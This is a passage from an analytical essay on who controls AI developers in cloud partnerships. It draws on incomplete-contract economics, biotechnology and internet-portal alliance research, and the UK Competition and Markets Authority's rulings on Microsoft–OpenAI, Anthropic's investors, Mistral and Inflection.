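The cloud company has a similar choice about whether to spend 50 on a specialised computer cluster that adds 80 to joint value. With no claim on the model, it receives half of the 80, which is less than the cluster costs, so it doesn't build. A licence to run the model on the cluster even after the partnership ends would make the cluster worth 40 to the company outside the deal. The company would then receive that 40 plus half of the remaining 40, or 60 in total, so it would build.

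In general, an investment that adds V to joint value and r to the investor's own outside option brings the investor ½(V + r). Only the part of the outside option that comes from the investment affects the incentive to invest. A licence worth 40 whether or not the cloud company built anything would improve the company's bargaining position but give it no extra reason to build.

The table shows what each company gains, after its costs, if the two investments don't affect each other.

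| Arrangement | Who invests | Developer gains | Cloud company gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tied to one cloud, no licence | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer can move, no licence | Developer | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Developer tied to one cloud, licence | Cloud company | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Developer can move, licence | Both | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two companies do best when each can leave the partnership and still use the model. This is a plausible reason for a developer to stay independent and free to use other clouds while its partner gets lasting rights to use the model. This is easier to arrange with software than with a printing press, because both companies can use copies of the same weights at once. If the licence were exclusive and the developer couldn't take its model elsewhere, the developer's share would fall back to 30 and it would stop investing.

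Outside options can also encourage wasteful spending. Suppose the developer could spend 10 on making its software easier to move, with no benefit to the partnership. If this raised its outside option by 30, the developer would receive 15 more and so would spend the money, although the two companies together would lose 10. For this reason, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note in *Theory of Firm Scope* that taking assets away from someone sometimes improves their incentives.

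The example also leaves out what the partners learn from each other. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, talked to people who work on alliances and found them more concerned with such spillovers than with hold-up. Suppose the developer's work on the chips also teaches the cloud company something worth 20 to its own AI team, even if the partnership ends. The developer's share then falls from 45 to 35, so the developer declines again. This is a real possibility when the cloud company is also building its own models.

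### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

The right to decide is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand the choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board, but they often approve whatever the board proposes.

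In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options. Either, both or neither may find out what the projects are worth. A boss who finds out picks the project that is best for the boss. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the boss approves it, because the alternative is to choose blindly or do nothing. If the boss finds out 20% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time, independently, the boss makes the real choice in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 64%. In the other 16%, neither finds out and nothing happens.

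A boss who investigates more gains control, but the subordinate then has less reason to look for good projects, because the boss may reject them. Aghion and Tirole therefore think a boss should hand over the formal right to decide when the decision matters more to the subordinate than to the boss, or when their interests are close.

Suppose a cloud company has the right to keep a new model off its marketplace. The developer has spent months training and testing the model, while the cloud company has only a few days to read a report on it. The cloud company has formal authority over the listing, but the developer has most of the real authority. The positions can also be reversed, as when a developer has the right to cut off abusive customers but depends on the host to find them.

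Some of the conditions that weaken a boss's real authority are common in cloud partnerships. One is overload, which affects a marketplace that sells many developers' models. Another is urgency. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss makes only a cursory check when a product will soon be obsolete, and AI models become obsolete quickly. Having several bosses can also weaken oversight, because each gets only part of the benefit of checking and is tempted to leave the work to the others. Anthropic's three cloud providers could easily do this. Aghion and Tirole add that several monitors may do better than one if checking gets much harder for a single monitor the more it does.

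They find that a subordinate whose interests differ from the boss's may withhold information, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate's proposal. This is their most awkward result for anyone who wants cloud companies to supervise developers. If a cloud partner gained a veto over releases, the developer might share fewer worrying test results, so the veto would need a separate obligation to disclose them.

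### Promises that no court can enforce

Partners also rely on understandings that they never write into a contract or that a court could not check. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) call these relational contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. They mention a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and its trade union that still had important gaps, which the two sides filled informally. Such promises hold only if each side expects to gain more from future dealings than from breaking its word now.

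Suppose a cloud company has informally promised a developer first access to scarce chips. The company could make an extra 10 today by selling them to somebody else, but the developer would then stop cooperating, which would cost the company 2 a year from next year on. At an interest rate of 10%, losing 2 a year forever is equivalent to losing 20 today, so the company keeps its promise. At 25%, it is equivalent to losing only 8, so the company breaks its promise. The company would also break its promise if it expected the partnership to end within a few years. Doubts about whether a partnership will last can therefore weaken it further, because informal promises are the first to be broken.

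Ownership affects how tempting it is to break a promise. In Baker and colleagues' model, a buyer promises a supplier a bonus if the product turns out well. If the buyer owns the asset used to make the product, it can refuse the bonus and keep the product. If the supplier owns the asset, the buyer has to pay at least what the product would fetch elsewhere. This protects the supplier, but also gives it a reason to waste effort making the product more attractive to other buyers. A developer that keeps its model's weights is protected in the same way. If it gave its partner a copy under a permanent licence, it would have less to withhold if the partner broke a promise.

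### Could a better contract do the same job?

All of this assumes that ownership matters because nobody can write a complete contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a tension in that assumption. The companies in these models cannot describe what will happen, yet they can estimate how much money they are likely to make from it, which they must do to decide whether to invest.

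Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later. A developer and a cloud company might not know which chip they will want in 2031, but they could agree now on how to divide what it will be worth. The contract would set up a procedure for proposing a chip and reporting its value, with rules that make honest reporting the best strategy. Under certain conditions, the companies would then do as well as if they had described every possibility from the start. In the worked example, the right contract would get both the software and the cluster built without giving either company a licence or a way out.

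The obvious difficulty is that if the procedure produces a result that is bad for both sides, they will be tempted to ignore it and renegotiate. A threat that both expect to cancel doesn't deter lying. Maskin and Tirole reply that fully rational companies could find ways to commit not to renegotiate. They also show that, in the usual models, their result survives renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse.

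Hart and Moore answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory the rigorous basis that Maskin and Tirole had found missing. Maskin and Tirole cite it as one of several papers in which the best contract is no contract at all, but consider these results special cases. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), Maskin nonetheless calls the literature's insights about ownership valuable and objects only to some of the foundations.

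Hart later gave up the assumption of perfect rationality. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku explains that he came to treat a contract as a reference point against which people judge whether they got what they deserve. A seller who feels cheated by the final price may deliberately supply something worse. A simple fixed price can therefore be better than a clever formula, because it leaves less to feel cheated about. Hart ran experiments and found the tendency he had assumed. A cloud company that felt cheated could likewise deliver every chip it owes but send its best engineers to another customer.

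The supplement also notes that nobody sees Maskin and Tirole's procedures in the real economy. That matters somewhat for cloud partnerships, since Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly rewritten their agreement and so have plainly not committed to never renegotiating it. But the parts of the agreement that outsiders haven't seen could contain such procedures.

### Why ownership doesn't produce safety testing

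Suppose either company in the worked example can run a safety test that costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 50 to people outside the partnership, such as fraud victims. The test adds nothing to the partnership's joint value or to either company's outside option, so the company that runs it pays 10 and gets nothing in return.

No change of ownership would give the companies a financial reason to run the test, because the gain goes to people outside their bargain. If the cloud company bought the developer, the merged company would pay 10 for the test and get nothing back. The same is true if the developer bought the data centres. One of Maskin and Tirole's contracts wouldn't help either, since the two companies would use it to raise their joint value, and the test lowers that value by 10. The developer skipped the work on the chips for a different reason, which was that its partner would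 take too much of the gain. Reassigning rights could solve that problem.

Grossman and Hart call an allocation of control optimal when it gives the two managers the highest combined payoff. Their theory helps predict which company will end up with control. It provides no grounds for saying which company ought to have a safety duty, because the calculation excludes the people that duty would protect. A legislature might still put the duty on the company with control, but it would need a further reason, such as that company's ability to do the work cheaply.

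Developers do test their models, partly because some of the harm from an accident falls on them. Suppose an accident would also cost the partnership 15 in lost business, so that the test adds 15 to joint value. A merged company would run the test because 15 exceeds its cost of 10. A separate developer that depended on one cloud would receive only 7.5 and would not run it. If customers on every cloud cared about the test, it would also raise the developer's outside option by 15, so the developer would receive the full 15 and run it. Ownership can therefore affect safety through the harm that falls on the companies. The harm of 50 to outsiders still does not affect the decision unless the people in charge care about it for its own sake or the law makes them pay for it.

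Hart and Moore advise against giving control to outsiders. A person who contributes nothing to the joint value but has some control over the assets can demand a share of the proceeds, which leaves less for those who invest. They allow an exception for an outsider who casts the deciding vote between two partners, though they show that allocating ownership at random would work better. By this standard, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a mistake, because its trustees have power but no financial stake. The trust makes more sense if the founders wanted someone inside the company to weigh its effects on the public.

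## What does research on alliances predict about who ends up in control?

Economists have checked these theories against real contracts, many of them from biotechnology. A small biotechnology firm often finances its research through an alliance, in which a large drug company pays for the work and gets rights to the results. Biotechnology firms raised $6.2 billion this way in 1998, three times what they raised from private and public share sales combined, according to *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005). These alliances look a lot like cloud partnerships, because the small firm has the scientific knowledge and the large one has the money and the customers.

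### Dependence and coordination

In 1978 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations*. They argued that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. A company depends more on a supplier when the resource is vital, the supplier is free to withhold it, and there are few other sources. Chips are vital to a developer and hard to find elsewhere, although a long contract limits the cloud company's freedom to withhold them.

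Grossman and Hart expected control to go to the company whose investment matters more, because both companies gain from that. But under resource dependence theory, a desperate company may give up control even though this harms the partnership.

Aghion and Tirole combined the two ideas in a 1994 model of research alliances. Suppose a project is worth 100 if the research firm controls it, but only 80 if the financing firm does, because the researchers then put in less effort. The financing firm gets 50 in the first case and 60 in the second. A research firm with 15 in cash can pay its partner to give up control, which leaves both better off. A research firm with no cash could offer a bigger share of later profits instead, but its researchers would then have less reason to work hard. The financing firm therefore keeps control, and the project is worth 80 instead of 100.

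If the model is right, research firms with little money should give up more control, and their alliances should do worse. Once the research firm has money, both sides should also want to renegotiate, because they can share a gain of 20.

Control can also help partners coordinate their work. In *The Architecture of Cooperation*, Ranjay Gulati and Harbir Singh (1998) studied why some alliances adopt hierarchical controls like those of a single company, such as a chain of command and standard procedures. They found that partners chose such controls when each expected to have to keep adjusting its work to the other's, as well as when they feared being cheated, which was the usual explanation. A developer and a cloud company that design a chip together might therefore need joint management even if the developer were rich.

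### What money buys in a biotechnology alliance

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied 200 biotechnology alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They counted how many of 25 control rights each contract gave to the financing firm. These rights include managing clinical trials, manufacturing the product, shelving a project, owning the patents and having a seat on the research firm's board.

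Richer research firms gave up fewer rights. In one estimate, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity (a firm's assets minus its debts) was associated with giving the financing firm about 1.1 fewer rights, from a starting point of nearly ten. This relationship is unlikely to be chance, but the research firm's equity and patents and the state of the stock market together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the number of rights given up. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a research firm with about $840 million of equity would give up no rights, so it isn't a reliable guide to OpenAI or Anthropic.

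Some of the results fit the theory badly. Under the theory, a research firm should keep more control at the earliest stages, when it is hardest to write down what its scientists ought to do. But financing firms got more rights in early projects, although Lerner and Merges warn that other differences between firms may explain this. Extra patents were also associated with more rights for the financing firm when the research firm was poor. Lerner and Merges took this as a reason to doubt that companies design alliances to maximise their joint value.

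The most extreme of the cases studied is ALZA, an American company that developed ways of delivering drugs. In January 1978 it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. It signed an alliance with the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy, which got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes and the right to block any other alliance. Even so, the two companies argued constantly. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and in November 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and agreed to sell its shares back. Ciba-Geigy had about as much formal authority as a contract can provide, but ALZA's researchers kept a good deal of the real authority.

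ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. In early 1991 it feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money. So it sold shares to the public first, in May, and in December announced an alliance that gave it an equal role in planning American marketing.

Repligen, another small firm, made a more direct trade for control in its 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly. It accepted a lower royalty than it had first expected so that it could manufacture the drug itself, but Lilly agreed to buy the drug from it at a price above Repligen's expected costs. A count of rights doesn't capture trades like this, because it shows who got manufacturing but not what they gave up for it.

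### Deals made when money is scarce

Investor demand for biotechnology shares rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with any one firm. This helps researchers, because a firm that needs money in a bad year is in a weak position even if its science is good. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, studied 200 agreements and found that small firms seem to rely more on alliances when public share sales fall sharply.

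Lerner and Tsai (2000) had reported the main results in a working paper with the same title. Alliances did significantly worse if the companies signed them when finance was scarce and gave the large company most of the control. Companies were also more likely to renegotiate these than other agreements if the market improved. The book *From Breakthrough to Blockbuster* (2022), excerpted in The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, describes this worse performance as a lower chance of producing a drug approved by the US regulator.

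Firms that signed bad deals in bad years may have had worse drugs to begin with. That might explain the failures, but it is a less convincing explanation of the renegotiations, because a rising stock market makes it easier for a firm to raise money elsewhere without making its drug any better.

In Lerner and Merges' data, the state of the market mattered only for the five rights they considered most important to running the alliance, such as managing clinical trials and marketing the product. Financing firms got fewer of those five when biotechnology firms were raising more money from the public. The total number of rights had almost no connection with the state of the market.

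Renegotiation can hurt the smaller company. *Alliance Dynamics for Entrepreneurial Firms* notes that such firms tend to tailor investments to one partner without enough protection in the contract, which exposes them to hold-up when the partner renegotiates.

### Reputation, shares and exclusivity

A firm can also gain bargaining power from its reputation, because having well-connected past partners makes it easier to find new ones. Ozmel, Yavuz and colleagues found in *Network Prominence, Bargaining Power, and the Allocation of Value Capturing Rights* that better-connected drug companies got more rights from biotechnology firms, including rights to unexpected discoveries. A biotechnology firm normally keeps such discoveries unless the contract gives them away. Better-connected biotechnology firms gave up fewer rights, but their connections mattered less when investors were eager to buy shares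 in new companies.

Large companies rarely get anything close to the control Ciba-Geigy had over ALZA. Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, analysed 126 contracts for early-stage genetic research. The financing company bought shares in 81 of the deals, but typically only about 5% of the research firm's value. Fewer than a fifth of the deals with private firms gave the financing company board seats, and none gave it a majority. The committees that ran the joint projects normally had equal numbers from each side, so either side could block a decision.

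One of these contracts resembles Microsoft's old arrangement with OpenAI. Bayer bought more than $96 million of shares in Millennium Pharmaceuticals, and a Bayer representative could attend board meetings twice a year. Bayer also had to promise not to increase its stake for three years. Robinson and Stuart think restrictions like this suggest that shares can bring control even without votes or board seats. If so, Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic may give them some influence, although the contracts show only that the smaller firms worried about this kind of influence.

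A company may also take shares in its partner as a substitute for trust. In *Network effects in the governance of strategic alliances* (2007), Robinson and Stuart found that the financing company took smaller stakes, and pledged more money, when the two firms were better connected through past alliances. They attribute this to the network itself discouraging bad behaviour.

The closest research to a study of AI distributors is on internet portals, websites such as Yahoo and AOL where many people began browsing in the 1990s. *Designing Alliance Contracts* (Elfenbein and Lerner, 2003) covers a random sample of 106 contracts between portals and companies that wanted to reach their users. About 40% barred the portal from an alliance with any of its partner's competitors. Only 15% restricted the partner's alliances with other portals, although portals were usually far more popular than their partners.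 Size alone doesn't determine which company accepts exclusivity, perhaps because a small company can pay for it.

In *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, Elfenbein and Lerner found support both for Grossman and Hart's theory and for Aghion and Tirole's warning that a company short of money may lose rights it ought to have. They also found that a lopsided relationship brought more restrictions on the partner, whichever side had the larger audience. The samples omit deals between two established companies, because companies had to file only contracts that mattered to their investors.

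Many portal contracts contained contingent rights, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, AOL made 1-800-Flowers its exclusive seller of fresh-cut flowers, but required it to deal with serious software faults within two business days. If 1-800-Flowers failed to do so, AOL could end or renegotiate the deal. Elfenbein and Lerner (2012), in *Exclusivity, contingent control rights, and the design of internet portal alliances*, found that the more exclusively a contract bound one company, the more likely the other was to have such rights. The 2003 paper also found contingent rights more often in younger parts of the industry, where the future was harder to predict.

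### Testing the predictions on OpenAI and Anthropic

For AI, this research predicts that a cloud partner will have the most control when the developer has few other sources of money or computing, and will lose some as the developer finds others. Nobody can repeat Lerner and Merges' count for AI, because there are only a handful of large partnerships and the companies keep many of the terms secret. The public amendments to the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI are the best available substitute.

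The research predicts the general direction correctly. Microsoft began as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by April 2026 it had given up that exclusivity and OpenAI had other large suppliers.

OpenAI also seems to have made financial concessions in exchange for more independence from Microsoft, as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest. It promised to buy more from Azure in the same agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, and it lost its share of Microsoft's revenue when Microsoft gave up exclusivity over sales. The companies didn't describe these changes as exchanges, but Repligen's royalty shows how such a trade can work.

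The April 2026 amendment also fits the portal research, because it removed an exclusive term and a contingent one together. It ended exclusivity and stopped OpenAI's payments from depending on its technological progress. This is only one partnership, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

OpenAI won the right to buy from other suppliers in January 2025, months before its large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, so those contracts can't have caused the change. Exclusivity may be the reason OpenAI didn't sign them earlier, and it may have had offers that outsiders never saw. Microsoft could also have had its own reasons to loosen the contract, such as not wanting to pay for every data centre OpenAI asked for. In that case, the contract would have loosened without any change in OpenAI's bargaining power.

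Microsoft gave up most of its power to restrict OpenAI's dealings with other companies, but it kept its licence to the models and became a large shareholder. Better financing seems to have increased OpenAI's freedom to work with other companies more than it reduced Microsoft's access to the technology.

Anthropic fits the prediction in one respect. It had both Amazon and Google as partners early on, and neither got voting rights or the right to exclude the other. But Anthropic has more ties than most developers, and according to Robinson and Stuart's findings, a well-connected firm should not need to sell large stakes. Amazon and Google still held large stakes in Anthropic when it went public, possibly just because they wanted the profits.

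The biotechnology studies also measure dependence mainly in money. A biotechnology firm with cash can hire scientists and rent a laboratory, but an AI developer with cash may be unable to get enough chips. Anthropic's stock market listing is therefore only partly like ImmuLogic's. It should make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies for investment, and so reduce what they can ask for in return. But it may not reduce their power as suppliers much until there is more computing capacity to buy.

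### Control without ownership

In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control much of the AI industry without owning the companies in it. A developer may be legally independent, but it trains its models on their machines, sells through their platforms and takes their money. On this view, the large companies can steer what the developer works on and profit from the results, while the developer bears more of the risk.

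Rikap's evidence comes largely from mapping which organisations write papers together for the main AI conferences and which companies invest in AI start-ups. She finds the large technology companies at the centre of these networks. In related work, she points out that these companies write papers with many universities and firms but share ownership of very few patents. She takes this as a sign that they collect knowledge from many partners and keep most of the commercial rights.

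The alliance studies support part of this argument. Drug companies regularly got rights over trials, manufacturing and marketing with a small stake and no board majority, so contracts commonly give companies control without ownership. Ozmel and colleagues also found that companies with a central position in a network get better terms.

But Microsoft's position at the centre of a network is evidence of opportunity, and doesn't show that it has changed a decision at OpenAI, any more than a list of a bank's borrowers shows that the bank runs their businesses. Co-writing a paper is an even weaker tie, since researchers do it for many reasons. Rikap also needs to explain how much control Microsoft loses when exclusivity ends, since the end of exclusivity should count as a loss of control if exclusivity is a sign of it.

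In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, which had promised the company billions of dollars. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days Altman was back at OpenAI with a largely new board. Someone who agrees with Rikap can cite Altman's return, while a critic can cite the board's ability to dismiss him without consulting Microsoft. The episode suggests that Microsoft couldn't make the decision but could make it very hard for the board to sustain. Microsoft's offer was only part of the pressure, however, because most of the staff had threatened to leave.

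Rikap's argument is also more convincing for small start-ups that rely on a single cloud than for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose loss would hurt the cloud companies most. Even for those two, the argument is a good reason not to assume that a cloud company without votes has no influence.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug in clinical trials has a sponsor, the company or person legally responsible for the trial. When a contract gives one partner the right to manage trials, both sides know that legal duties come with it. When the financing firm managed the trials in Lerner and Merges' sample, it also had the right to shelve projects 91% of the time. In the AI partnerships, the developer normally tests the model, and no published term lets the cloud partner stop a release because of the results.

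The cloud companies also compete with the developers they finance. Drug companies sometimes have a similar conflict, and many of the contracts Robinson and Stuart read required the drug company to pursue the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told them there was no explicit way to check this. In the version they published in 2007, Robinson and Stuart suggest that the prospect of a lawsuit may help enforce such terms. It would be at least as hard to prove that Amazon's sales staff were pushing Claude less than Amazon's own models.

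Lerner and Merges checked whether alliances between similar firms distorted their results. The link between money and control stayed about the same when they left out alliances between two biotechnology firms or between firms of similar size. This makes the finding more reliable for an ordinary research firm and its customer, but it is of little help in predicting what happens when the financing firm sells a rival product.

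Drug companies usually fund a project inside a firm, and they often keep the right to end the agreement. In one contract that Robinson and Stuart studied, the financing company, Biogen, could leave after two years with six months' notice, while its research partner, Curagen, could leave only if Biogen broke the agreement. Lerner and Malmendier studied 580 biotechnology research agreements and found such exit rights more common where the research was hard to specify in a contract. The largest commitments in the cloud partnerships instead bind the research firm to keep paying.

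## Do competition authorities think the cloud companies control the developers?

Competition authorities can look into this question more closely than economists or journalists because they can order companies to hand over contracts and internal messages. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, ruled on five deals between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed of these rulings, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), followed a 15-month investigation. At the companies' request, the CMA deleted many confidential details from the published text, sometimes including what Microsoft did, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

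### Three levels of control

The CMA can review a deal that brings two businesses under common control, and UK law recognises three levels of control. A company with a controlling interest has outright voting control of another. A company with de facto control can determine another's policy without a majority of the votes. A company with material influence can affect another's policy, for example by vetoing some proposals, but can't determine it. Policy here means how a business behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

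A list of shareholders doesn't show whether a cloud company has material influence or de facto control over a developer. Suppose the cloud company has no votes in the developer but supplies all its computers, and the developer wants to sell its model on a rival's cloud. If the developer delays the plan because it fears slow chip deliveries, the cloud company has material influence. If the developer has to follow the cloud company's wishes on this and every other important commercial question, the cloud company has de facto control.

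The CMA examines the commercial reality of a deal as well as its legal form. It considers votes and board seats, but also whether supply contracts and loans make the developer dependent enough for the other company to influence or decide its policy. There is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and material influence itself can be weak or strong.

Moving up a level can count as a new merger. The CMA normally has four months to refer a merger for a full investigation, counted from the deal or from when its main facts come out, whichever is later. This deadline affected the OpenAI case. The CMA believes Microsoft gained material influence with its first investment in 2019, but it didn't investigate then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It again decided against investigating in 2023, after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, because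 it thought the level of influence hadn't changed.

When the CMA started investigating in December 2023, it was too late to review what had happened in 2019. The CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019, an admission that carried little risk because the CMA could no longer act on it.

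### The events of November 2023

The CMA opened its investigation because Sam Altman was dismissed as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 and returned five days later. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time. Three of the non-profit's six board members held senior jobs at OpenAI, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the other three were independent.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. According to the CMA, Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement, and the board's reasons were unrelated to the partnership.

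On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On the morning of 21 November, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join the lab. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

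The CMA looked for evidence that Microsoft had directed these events. It found that Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing them was not decisive. The CMA redacted the next sentence, which may give its reason. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. The CMA therefore called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

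This seems a fair reading of the evidence, although it understates how much the staff's threat depended on Microsoft. Hundreds of employees could threaten to resign more convincingly because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but using it could have left OpenAI with hardly any researchers.

### Microsoft's investment

The CMA then examined three possible sources of control, starting with money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, which made it OpenAI's largest investor. Internal documents showed regular contact between the two companies' senior managers, and the CMA found that Microsoft had used its position to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA gave two examples, one from before the 2023 agreements and one from a Microsoft strategy document of August 2023, but it redacted what happened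 in the first and what Microsoft considered in the second.

Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft's veto rights were mostly standard investor protections. Earlier agreements let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and banks gave it a $4.4 billion credit line.

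An ordinary investor protection can give its holder a lot of leverage at the right moment. OpenAI was already planning the restructuring it completed in October 2025 when it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the plan to gain more influence. The CMA classed the relevant right, which its published text does not name, as a financial investor protection, but thought that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

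### Microsoft's supply of computing

The CMA found that Microsoft could put "significant pressure" on OpenAI because it controlled OpenAI's computing. Microsoft had done something that made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but the CMA redacted what it was.

In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft loosened its exclusivity and agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, which planned to start by investing $100 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The CMA thought the new freedom had "important limitations", since it did not extend to OpenAI's API. It concluded that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

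The CMA relied particularly on these recent changes when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It did not say whether it would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier. *Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed some of their terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA may have reduced Microsoft's influence without ruling against it.

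### Microsoft's rights to the models

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contract contained consent provisions. The CMA explains that such provisions give one company a say in another's commercial activities, but it redacted which activities these covered. Early in the investigation, both companies made a statement about the provisions. The CMA then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that seem to have contradicted the statement, but it redacted both the statement and the instances.

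Three examples are partly public. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product using OpenAI's API instead. In the same months Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft seems to have eventually been content with this. In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue a third plan, which the CMA does not describe.

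However, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to do. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Macfarlanes expects examples like these to matter a lot in future cases.

A developer shows its independence by doing something its partner opposes, so OpenAI's deal with Apple is weak evidence if Microsoft didn't mind it. ChatGPT Enterprise is better evidence because it competed with Microsoft's own products, although Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue and so had some reason to tolerate the competition.

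### The conclusion, and OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's power while the CMA was investigating. In December 2023 it said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, and that it alone chose its models and decided how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. In September 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft had some kind of power over five critical inputs, and it gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. The CMA redacted the names of the inputs and OpenAI's description of the power.

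OpenAI stood to gain from both accounts. In 2023 it probably wanted the investigation to end quickly. By September 2024 it was preparing to restructure and may have hoped a regulator's attention would help it get better terms from Microsoft. The second account is more believable because it came with examples and the CMA found similar evidence in the companies' documents.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so there was no new merger for it to review. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, especially in cloud computing and office software, but it never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. It said its ruling was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

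### The CMA's other rulings

The CMA ruled on the other four deals in 2024.

| Deal | Date of ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Material influence left undecided |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
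| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but no de facto control |

The simplest case was Mistral, a French developer. The CMA explained in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) that a computing or sales contract might give a cloud company material influence only if it made the developer dependent, for instance by tying the developer to one supplier or restricting how it sells its technology. Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and others. Microsoft had lent Mistral €15 million, which would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares.

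Google had more ways to influence Anthropic, including a right to be consulted on important business questions. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) noted that other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic could also turn to other suppliers and investors. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

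This ruling also shows that an authority may know little about a partnership before it investigates. Google's consultation rights came from a side letter that the two companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

Amazon was the harder case because it was Anthropic's main supplier. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that contracts for computing and sales, together with consultation rights, could in principle create material influence. But the CMA could review the deal only if Anthropic had more than £70 million in UK turnover, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of a product or service there. The deal met neither condition, so the CMA stopped without deciding whether Amazon had material influence.

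The two Anthropic rulings leave a gap because the CMA's finding on Google depended partly on Amazon's presence, but the CMA made no finding on Amazon. The turnover test would probably not stop a similar case today. The spending figures Kahn reported imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, and a UK share of 1% would be well over £70 million.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, an American developer, including two of its founders, and bought a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treated this as a merger, because AI models soon become obsolete without people to improve them. The CMA added that hiring a team might count as a merger even without a licence. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot,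 Pi, was a weak competitor.

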